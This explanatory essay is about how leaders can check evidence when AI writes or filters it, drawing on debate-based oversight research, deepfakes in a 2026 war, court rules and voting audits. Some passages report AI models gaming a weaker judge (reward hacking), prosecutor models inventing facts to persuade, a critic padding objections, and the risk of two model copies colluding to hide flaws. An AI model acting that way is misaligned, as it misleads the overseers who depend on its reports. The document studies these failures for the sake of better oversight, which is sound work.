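In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. AI debaters could see the stories, and a separate tool marked which of their quotations were real. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning one AI expert and 88% after a debate. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while a more persuasive single expert led to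 less accurate ones.

The single expert was a weak baseline for debate because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which also found that debate did better than a single expert, acknowledged this weakness in its own comparison.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The halving game works only if the rival knows which half is wrong. In 2020, researchers running practice debates found that a dishonest debater could avoid this test by splitting a false claim into many plausible steps. The opponent might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to find the bad step. If the advisor presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, a rival that has to guess will find the error one time in 1,000. When the rival guesses wrong, the advisor looks to the minister like someone defending a long but correct calculation.

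*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the rival no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. If neither system can find the mistake, the estimator can give many of the smaller claims slightly lower probabilities. The prover can't show that any one of these probabilities is unreasonable, so its argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average using about as much computation as a dishonest prover.

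The method also rejects some correct arguments. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 90%. At 99.9% each, it drops to 37%. Few provers could show which per-step probability is right. The method therefore accepts only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in these probabilities. One example is a case for safety that rests on several overlapping tests. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

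Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject unstable arguments. That is true when the advisor argues that the dam is safe. But a correct, unstable argument that the dam will fail could also be rejected, so the minister shouldn't treat a rejected argument as false.

### What debate achieved in 2026

Even a sound set of rules needs a capable critic and a careful judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable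 improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that the minister should spend her time checking one good objection.

Training with debate can also stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Adding a critic kept accuracy up for much longer and raised its peak from 72.6% to 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly.

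In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which impressed the judge, and it won on almost every question. The team fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, although such a short limit can make the critic leave out something the judge needs to know.

Debate made people's verdicts more accurate in an October study, but the verdicts were still unreliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of them began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Questioning a single expert did not help. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones,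 raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges had mixed results in the same study. When the judges started without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved after discussing a debate, but panels of seven copies of one model did not. In the single-model panels, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one.

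### Mock trials without a defence

A courtroom experiment shows what a persuader may learn when nobody opposes it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models as prosecutors, using records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade an AI juror, who in the harder version began with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt rose.

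On 100 trials kept back for testing, the smaller model raised the juror's belief to about 59% on average before training and 96% afterwards. The number of facts it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in 1804 while rumours of a ghost were frightening the neighbourhood, the model invented the fact that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

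Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Listing forbidden tactics:** this reduced misconduct slightly at first, but the effect faded with training. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew the rules they were breaking.
- **Training on honest examples first:** this had a larger effect, which also weakened once the models were rewarded only for persuading.
- **Deducting reward for each forbidden tactic:** this cut the average number of tactics by more than half, and by 60 to 72% when combined with honest examples from a stronger model. It worked better against bullying the juror than against distorting the facts, and the prosecutors became less persuasive.
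- **Teaching the models to recognise invented facts:** they became almost perfect at this, but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Some inventions seem to have been honest mistakes, since the models often judged their own invented facts to be true. An oath would not prevent such mistakes, because it deters only deliberate lies.

The juror was unusually easy to fool because its instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer. The same AI model that served as the juror also counted the inventions by comparing the prosecutor's claims with the evidence list. This suggests an opponent with access to the list could have exposed many of them. The experiment did not test this, and the model's count may contain errors.

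### How courts are adapting to AI evidence

American courts already face evidence made by AI. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs asked the court in March 2025 to decide the case without a trial. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits. Two videos appeared to show a witness who was also in another exhibit that seemed to be real, so the judge could compare them. The suspect videos lacked facial expressions and repeated themselves. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* adds that the speech was monotone and the mouth did not match the words.

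EDRM, a legal-technology organisation, points out that the plaintiffs' account also relied on an Apple feature that the phone in question could not run. The judge dismissed the case on 9 September 2025. PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference?* explains that she considered a fine too light and a criminal referral too severe.

The case offers limited reassurance because the fakes were crude and the judge had a comparison video. Nobody knows how many better fakes have passed unnoticed.

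A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, addresses the separate problem of genuine computer output that may be wrong. If a party offered an AI system's conclusion without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony in Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The owner would then have to show that the advisor's method was reliable in order to present its safety report.

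The committee in charge voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft rule for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later it decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In late August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small conference on the rule for the autumn. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules cover machine-generated evidence. Some critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert, but the law professor Andrea Roth replied that courts already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive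 Votes*.

A separate draft addition to Rule 901 deals with deepfakes. A party who claimed that AI had fabricated a recording would first have to offer some evidence of this, so that nobody could exclude a genuine recording just by calling it fake. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

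### Identical or unequal opponents

Suppose the town's lawyers examine the safety report with the same AI model the owner used to write it. If the report is wrong about how water moves through mine waste, the model will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the report. Imagine that a different model would miss the mistake in 30 of 100 such reports, and the same model would miss it in 90. Even models from different companies often share errors, as the comparisons of forecasts and legal answers showed.

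Two copies might also cooperate on purpose. A zero-sum debate discourages this, but only if the systems care about nothing except winning. If both wanted the minister to keep trusting their model, both would gain by not pointing out its worst mistakes. They could do this without communicating, because each could predict what the other would do. The experiments by Carro's and Kenton's teams used one model for both sides, so their results don't show what would happen if the two sides shared a reason to deceive the judge.

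Unequal resources cause a different failure. If the owner discloses a million pages and the town can afford to read 20,000 chosen at random, the town has a 2% chance of seeing the one page that matters. AI can read the rest cheaply, but the owner can also use AI to write pages that are harder to interpret. Similarly, the proof for prover-estimator debate covers an honest estimator whose computing effort is comparable to the prover's, but not one with a thousandth as much.

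The minister can narrow the gap by giving the town's experts the raw data, a different AI model and enough money to run it. She could also pay them for each fault that a physical inspection confirms. Paying them for each fault that merely convinced her would give them a reason to impress her, as Google DeepMind's critic learned to impress its judge.

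## What leaders can still see for themselves

If two experts keep disagreeing about a dam, the minister responsible for it can visit and look for herself. She might notice a wet patch on the embankment that neither expert mentioned, and she would see it without relying on any software. Leaders rarely inspect things in person. They mostly see pictures that other people took and selected, along with summaries that other people wrote, and AI now helps with much of this work.

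### From a distant base to the president

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran damaged five American refuelling planes in Saudi Arabia in one of its counter-attacks. President Trump first learned of the damage from the media, according to *Trump Is Shown Daily Two-Minute Iran War Highlights That Emphasize U.S. Strikes*, a Particle.news digest of NBC reporting. The White House denied that he gets a narrow view of the war.

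The government hasn't published the route its report of the strike took. The table shows a plausible route and marks the points where AI can write, select or alter something.

| Step | What people do | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| The airfield | Crews inspect the planes and photograph them | Alter: phones and editing software sharpen the pictures |
| The base's report | An officer records how many planes are damaged, and how badly | Write: draft or shorten the report |
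| The satellite | Operators choose where to point it | Select: mark what has changed since the last image |
| The intelligence agency | Analysts judge what the marks mean | Write: produce standard reports |
| Regional headquarters | Officers decide what to send to the capital | Select: rank hundreds of reports by importance |
| The leader's staff | Aides decide what fits into the briefing | Write and select: summarise long documents |
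| The leader | Reads, watches and asks questions | Write: answer the leader's own questions through a chatbot |

Bad news can get lost on this route even if nobody lies. If it gets through each of the six steps before the leader nine times out of ten, it arrives only 53% of the time.

Some of these uses of AI are well documented. Breaking Defense reported that in June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, said the agency had begun circulating intelligence reports that software produced with no human involvement. The *New York Times* reported in January 2025 that CIA analysts could question chatbots imitating foreign presidents and prime ministers. The British government built a tool called Redbox, named after the red cases that carry ministers' papers, to help civil servants summarise policy and prepare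 briefings.

Some leaders also consult AI themselves. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. His office said he did not give them sensitive information. *New Scientist* found through a freedom of information request that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI. If a leader's staff used the same model to write the briefing, the second opinion may repeat the briefing's mistakes, though neither of these examples shows that AI misled anyone.

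AI can also change a picture when nobody means to deceive. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), reporting for the news agency AFP, described genuine war photographs that AI "enhancement" had subtly distorted. In another AFP example, a grainy frame from a video of a shooting showed a man holding a phone. After AI processed the frame, some people thought they saw a weapon.

People can distort a leader's view just by choosing what to show. According to an NBC report quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*, military officials made Trump a daily video, about two minutes long, of the most successful American strikes of the previous 48 hours. He also had other briefings, but some of his allies worried that he was not getting the complete picture. The Daily Beast quoted one official as saying "we can't tell him every single thing that happens". Every clip may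 have been genuine, but the video would have looked much the same whether the war was going well or badly.

The press gave the president a separate source of information, and he didn't believe it. In a post reproduced by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he wrote that four of the five planes were in service. Both accounts could be largely true, since crews can repair a lightly damaged plane in days. Someone at the airfield could have settled the question by looking at the planes.

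### Fake pictures of the war

Early in the war the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian attack. AFP's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that researchers traced them to a Google Earth picture of a different base, in Bahrain. A row of cars was in exactly the same places in the authentic picture and the one supposedly showing the destruction. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) dates the original to 10 February 2025 and reports that some of the buildings had changed shape.

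Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. A leader who heard only that the picture was fake might have wrongly concluded that the base was unharmed. A propagandist could have made the picture whether or not the attack succeeded, so neither the picture nor its exposure should change her opinion much.

The *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Many looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles, whereas people usually film real strikes at night and from far away. Dale (2026) reported in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* that fakes identified by experts had drawn tens of millions of views.

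Several videos purported to show the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. PolitiFact found that the lines on the ship in one video did not match real photographs of the carrier. Another video apparently came from the video game Arma 3. Duke traced it to a post from June 2025, months before the war (*Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, 2026).

Investigators exposed other fake satellite images in different ways:

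| What the fake claimed to show | What gave it away | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Burning oil fields in Qatar | A visible watermark from Google's Gemini | DW |
| A burning refinery in Qatar, posted in the name of the Chinese firm MizarVision | Every explosion was at nearly the same stage, and the firm has no account on X | DW |
| Jets bombing a plane painted on the ground in Iran | Gibberish coordinates and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark | AFP |
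| A fire at the civilian terminal of Niamey airport, in Niger | A satellite company's own image of the airport | AFP |

A better image generator will stop producing gibberish and cloned smoke. Comparing an image with an independent picture, as at Niamey, should still work against a more capable faker, provided the faker can't alter that picture too.

Fakes also fooled professional newsrooms. SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to three large databases used by the German media. *Der Spiegel* and other outlets published some of them. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports that the largest Dutch news agency removed about 1,000 photographs of Iran as a precaution. Journalists who zoomed in found meaningless writing on a wall and a gunman wearing two different shoes. According to The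 Decoder, a forensics company examined five images and judged three to be probably AI-generated.

Kaptur, a website about photography, explains that each agency in such a chain vouches for the one before it. An editor who found the same picture in all three German databases would still have had only one source. Editors also have little time to check. The broadcaster DW received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in early 2026, and looking at each for one second would take nearly 39 hours.

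### When the satellite pictures stopped

Satellite images were among the best ways to test claims about the war, but they became much harder to get. Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, normally releases its pictures within hours. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), the company imposed a four-day delay for the Gulf region on 6 March, soon lengthened it to 14 days and added Iran, and on 4 April stopped releasing pictures indefinitely. The American government had asked all satellite companies to do this. Vantor, a competitor, also restricted access.

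Planet had said it feared Iran would use the pictures to choose targets. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, thought a two-week delay would prevent that and doubted that an indefinite block was necessary. He guessed that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed.

A president has military satellites, so the block on satellite images didn't directly stop him from seeing events for himself. But it made it harder for journalists to find and report what his staff might have left out. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says that before the restrictions, reporters had used such images to conclude that an American missile was probably responsible for a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

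The *Washington Post* got around the block by using satellite images Iran had published of its own successes. Iran had an obvious motive to fake them, so reporters checked them against older Planet pictures and newer, less detailed ones from a European satellite, and they appeared genuine. Together with the older Planet pictures, Iran's images showed damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Iran's selection was as one-sided as the president's daily video, but it included what the video left out.

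On 30 July Google made satellite images easier to fake by adding an AI image generator to Google Earth, which many investigators use to check other pictures. Users could zoom in anywhere and type what they wanted to see. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that its journalists easily generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the nuclear weapons researcher Matt Korda added a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

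Google withdrew the feature the next day while it worked on stronger safeguards. It pointed out that the generated pictures never appeared in the main Google Earth view and that all of them carried the SynthID watermark. But the BBC found that people could get round the watermark check and make Gemini describe the fakes as real, according to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026). A minister shown a screenshot would do better to have someone open the same location in Google Earth and in another company's archive. This would expose an invented silo, but it might not expose an invented fire from that morning.

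Most leaders can't do this checking themselves. They rely on experts, as Kennedy relied on analysts who could recognize missile sites in aerial photographs of Cuba.

### Real evidence that people call fake

Fakes also make it easier to deny the truth. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it was faked. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend* in 2018.

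*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, covers the response to the strike on the school in Minab. Iranian authorities said that around 170 people had died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's government had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. When its foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves after the strike, some accounts run by Iranian opposition supporters abroad also dismissed it, calling it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was authentic.

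A fake burial picture was also circulating. A digital forensics expert who examined it for Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that AI had generated it. Someone who knew it was fake might reasonably, but wrongly, have distrusted the genuine picture. Another fake, which appeared the day before the war began, showed military equipment in the grounds of a different Iranian school. According to an article excerpted by Briefly, it carried a Gemini watermark, and the school replied that the equipment would not fit there. The article argues that the picture had already prepared people to see a school as a military target.

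Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation only has to create an "interval of doubt", because many people will have formed an opinion before the correction arrives. If a leader has to decide within hours, this delay may be enough to sway their decision. They also describe a video of Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Gaza in May 2025. Many people called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage genuine, but they consider its message that Palestinians welcomed the operation deceptive.

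Leaders can make the same mistake about evidence that reaches them. Trump was right that the pictures of the burning carrier were fake. But in the same series of statements, he said Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters had verified images of such boats filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, according to StratNews Global.

How much liars gain from this is uncertain. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) measured the effect in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation won back some support, but the tactic largely failed when people had seen video of the scandal. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection now.

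In March 2026 even a head of government struggled to prove that he was alive. After Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, appeared in a video, people claimed that a blurred frame showed six fingers and that he must be dead. He replied with a video from a café in which he held up his hands. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three independent teams found no significant evidence of manipulation, but many viewers remained unconvinced. A respected automatic detector had rated the café video over 95% likely to be AI-made, according to iAfrica's *AI-Generated Misinformation Reaches Unprecedented Levels Amid U.S.-Israel-Iran Conflict*. Reuters verified the video by matching its background to older footage of the café. A foreign leader who needed to be sure could have asked an ambassador to meet him.

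### Impostors on the line

A video call that seems live may be a recording. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. He made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. The police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance, so an unexpected question might have exposed them.

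In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The Associated Press, which saw a government cable about the messages, quoted an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. That December the FBI warned that people were still impersonating senior American officials, and dated the earliest cases to 2023.

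People are poor at recognising such fakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies and found that people classified real and fake material correctly about 55.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people judged real and AI-generated pictures and were right 62% of the time. If they did equally well on both kinds, someone judging a picture to be real multiplies the odds that it is by only about 1.6. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. All these tests used older fakes, and the participants knew they were taking a test, so a busy official today may well do worse.

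Leaders can check a caller's identity better by asking a question than by studying the caller's face. In 2024 an executive at Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This small random challenge would fail against an advisor that reads the executives' messages, unless the two had discussed the book only in person.

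Calling back is even simpler. Trump said he phoned a general after seeing the footage of the burning carrier, and the general told him that nobody had fired at it (Yeni Şafak, *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier*, 2026). The caller has to find the number independently, since one supplied in a suspicious message may lead to the same impostor. If the minister's advisor also runs her telephone system, she should borrow somebody else's phone and use a number she wrote down when she met the person she is calling.

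A call-back confirms who is speaking, but a real general can still hide bad news. Meeting him in person is less help in detecting this than many leaders think. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) reviewed experiments with more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had the impression of a man whose word could be relied on, but the meeting gave him no reliable evidence of what Hitler intended.

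Face-to-face sources are more useful when they describe something they have seen. The minister can ask the woman who reads the water level what it was last week, how she measured it and who else was there, and then ask the others separately. The minister hears details that a summary would omit, and the advisor can't alter them first.

### Going to look

To deceive someone who visits in person, a faker has to change the place itself. The German authorities did this at Theresienstadt, a ghetto and concentration camp in occupied Czechoslovakia, before letting a Red Cross delegation visit in June 1944. They planted gardens and painted buildings, and they deported about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the camp look less crowded. The visitors followed a prepared route, and one of them, Maurice Rossel, wrote a favourable report.

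The hosts could do this because they knew the date and the route. An unannounced visit gives them no time to prepare, but they can still react once the visitor arrives. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) studied unannounced inspections at almost 2,000 American hospitals. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks just before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff worked more carefully while inspectors were watching. In a Danish trial that randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections, the unannounced ones found no more problems.

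A visit is also a small sample. If people are going hungry in 5% of a country's villages, a leader who visits ten villages chosen at random has a 60% chance of seeing no hunger. If local officials choose the villages, the chance is close to 100%. She also can't see from a car that unemployment has risen from 5% to 6%. A statistical office can measure this by interviewing thousands of people, so she may do better to check how the office picks them than to trust what she saw on the road. A visit can even make her judgement worse, if the sight of one ruined street sways her more than a sound survey of the whole city.

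Direct observation is most valuable when a single visible fact would contradict the report. The two employees at Taum Sauk could see without statistics that the water was almost at the top of the wall. Similarly, an observer could count the planes in Saudi Arabia.

The minister's advisor would learn of her visit if it kept her diary or booked her car. She could roll two dice each morning and drive to the dam whenever both land on six, about ten times a year. Once there, she should choose where to walk, bring her own engineer and compare the water level with a mark painted on the wall. She may find an unreported crack or new drains around a gauge, but she won't see the pressure deep inside the embankment.

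## Keeping sources of evidence that do not pass through AI

A minister who visits a dam ten times a year needs someone to watch it on the other days, and AI will probably do more of that work. Governments and companies could pay to keep some evidence outside AI systems, but they can't afford to duplicate everything. Election officials have a similar problem because they have to convince the losing side that software counted the votes correctly.

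### A rule for voting machines

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that voting systems should be *software-independent*, meaning that if a hidden fault in the software changes the result, people have some way to find out.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests a way to test this. A system fails if an adversary who secretly replaced all its software could then change the winner without fear of detection. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails, because there is no other record to compare them with. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them passes, because people can also count the ballots by hand. The hand count also provides the correct result, so nobody has to rerun the election.

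Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He was sceptical of verifying the system because voting software is too complex for anyone to prove it correct at a reasonable cost. Officials can run test votes on election day, but malicious code might detect a test, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests.

Software independence helps only if someone does the check it makes possible. Some voting machines print a completed ballot for the voter to read before it is scanned. Rivest assumed that enough voters would notice a wrong one. In a mock election described in a 2020 paper by Matthew Bernhard and colleagues, the machines changed a vote on every printed ballot, and without prompting only 6.6% of voters reported the change to a poll worker.

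### How many ballots to count

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a reported result against a random sample of the paper. One common method, BRAVO, works like this in a race between two candidates:

1. Officials choose a risk limit, α, which is the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner.
2. They draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. If the reported margin is *m* (0.1 for a 55–45 result), each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1 + *m*, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 1 − *m*.
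3. They stop and confirm the result when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk limit.
4. If the score stays too low, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported one.

The score is the ratio *t*/*f* from the odds formula, with a tie as the alternative to the reported result. If the race was tied, the score stays the same on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

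If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average. It has to grow by ln(1/α) in total, which leads to the estimate that *DiffSum* (2015) gives for BRAVO:

ballots needed ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

The table shows the estimate for a 5% risk limit, and the working time if each ballot takes a minute.

| Reported margin | Ballots | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
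| 10% | 600 | 10 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 40 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 250 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 1,000 |

The number of ballots officials need to sample hardly depends on the size of the electorate unless the electorate is small. A country with 50 million voters needs about 600 ballots to confirm a 10% margin, but a town that cast 50,000 votes would have to count them all to confirm a 1% margin. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) points out that a sample of the estimated size is enough only a little more than half the time. For a 90% chance of finishing with one sample, officials should draw two to four times as many ballots.

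An exaggerated margin can also cause extra work. In an example from *ClipAudit* (2017), a candidate reported to have 70% of 50,000 votes actually received 60%. BRAVO will probably lead to a full count, even though the reported winner did win.

The minister can use the same arithmetic to decide how much checking to pay for. If hand measurements of water pressure scatter randomly around the true value, she needs 100 times as many to confirm a safety margin one-tenth as wide. A few measurements are enough when the pressure is far below the danger level.

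### What independence requires

The minister can apply Rivest's test to her dam by imagining that an adversary has rewritten every program her advisor runs. Could anyone still find out that the dam was failing? That depends on whether she has a channel that meets four conditions:

- **A different collector:** the person who gathers the evidence doesn't work for the advisor or take instructions from it.
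- **Different instruments:** the evidence doesn't depend on the advisor's sensors, software, samples or files.
- **Different incentives:** the collector gains from reporting bad news, or at least loses nothing.
- **No warning:** the advisor can't see the check or predict when and where it will happen.

A channel that meets only some of these conditions can still fail completely. If the advisor's gauge gives a false reading, an honest surveyor who uses it will report that reading. If she uses her own gauge but the owner can dismiss her, she may withhold the result.

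Meeting all four conditions doesn't prevent the advisor from influencing which options the minister considers. Rivest excluded a similar problem from his definition. A voting machine could display one candidate's name slightly more brightly and still record every vote correctly. Likewise, an independent gauge can confirm every number in a report that omits the option of draining the pond.

### Wirecard's missing money

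Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have large sums in Asian bank accounts that a trustee managed for it. Its auditor, EY, relied on the trustee to confirm the balances. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required this, according to The Irish Times (2023).

In March 2016 the trustee, Citadelle, told EY in writing that it had held no money for Wirecard at the end of 2015. EY then asked Wirecard to clarify, which gave the company it was auditing the chance to explain away the evidence. EY kept approving Wirecard's accounts, through the 2018 accounts.

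Wirecard said in 2019 that the money had moved to the Philippines. In June 2020 the two banks supposedly holding it told EY that they couldn't match the account numbers to any account, according to *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020). About €1.9 billion was missing. Both banks said Wirecard had never been a client, and the Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

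The trustee was a separate collector of evidence only on paper, because Wirecard could influence all its information about the accounts. Fortune reported on 30 June 2020 that the Singapore bank supposed to have held the earlier balances had later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee ever had such an account there. A reply from that bank would have been better evidence than any number of letters from the trustee.

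Journalists at the *Financial Times* and investors betting on a fall in Wirecard's share price did better than the auditor, whose incentives were different. They had raised doubts about the company for years. In 2019 the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new bets against the shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Independent sources are of little use if the authorities treat bad news from them as an attack.

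### Statistics, inspectors and spies

Governments already pay for several sources of evidence that could meet the four conditions. Official statistics are among the most valuable, because interviewers and price collectors gather facts that no minister could see for herself. But a government can easily damage its own statistics. Argentina's government began interfering with its statistical office in 2007, and the official inflation rate averaged about 8% a year between 2007 and 2011. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found an average of about 20% over the same period. The government also fined private economists who published their own estimates.

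A statistical office can also come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. In October 2023, Britain suspended its main employment estimates because fewer than one in five people approached were answering the survey behind them. An office could cheaply fill such gaps with a model's predictions, but the resulting figures would no longer be a separate check on that model.

Inspectors have their own instruments and the legal right to enter. American law forbids anyone to warn a mine that inspectors are coming. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010, guards radioed warnings anyway. Investigators also found that the company had recorded hazards in its internal production reports but left them out of the books it showed inspectors. If an AI system runs the gate and the cameras at the minister's dam, it will detect an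 inspector's arrival before the guards do.

Intelligence agencies try to protect themselves with sourcing standards, such as the American rules that require analysts to identify their sources and describe anything that might affect the sources' reliability. The need for these rules became obvious after February 2003, when Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. Most of the detail came from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making it up. American military intelligence had already judged another of the four to be a fabricator, but analysts kept using his information. A reader of an AI-written summary could be misled in a similar way unless she can trace each claim to a person who saw what it describes.

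### Evaluators inside AI companies

Governments depend on AI developers for much of what they know about the most capable systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised them "employee-like access". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that leading companies signed a White House accord later that month that encouraged them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

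Anthropic has given office space and access to its internal systems to six people from METR, the evaluator whose work on GPT-5.6 Sol appeared earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The six people can't access customer data or the design of the models.

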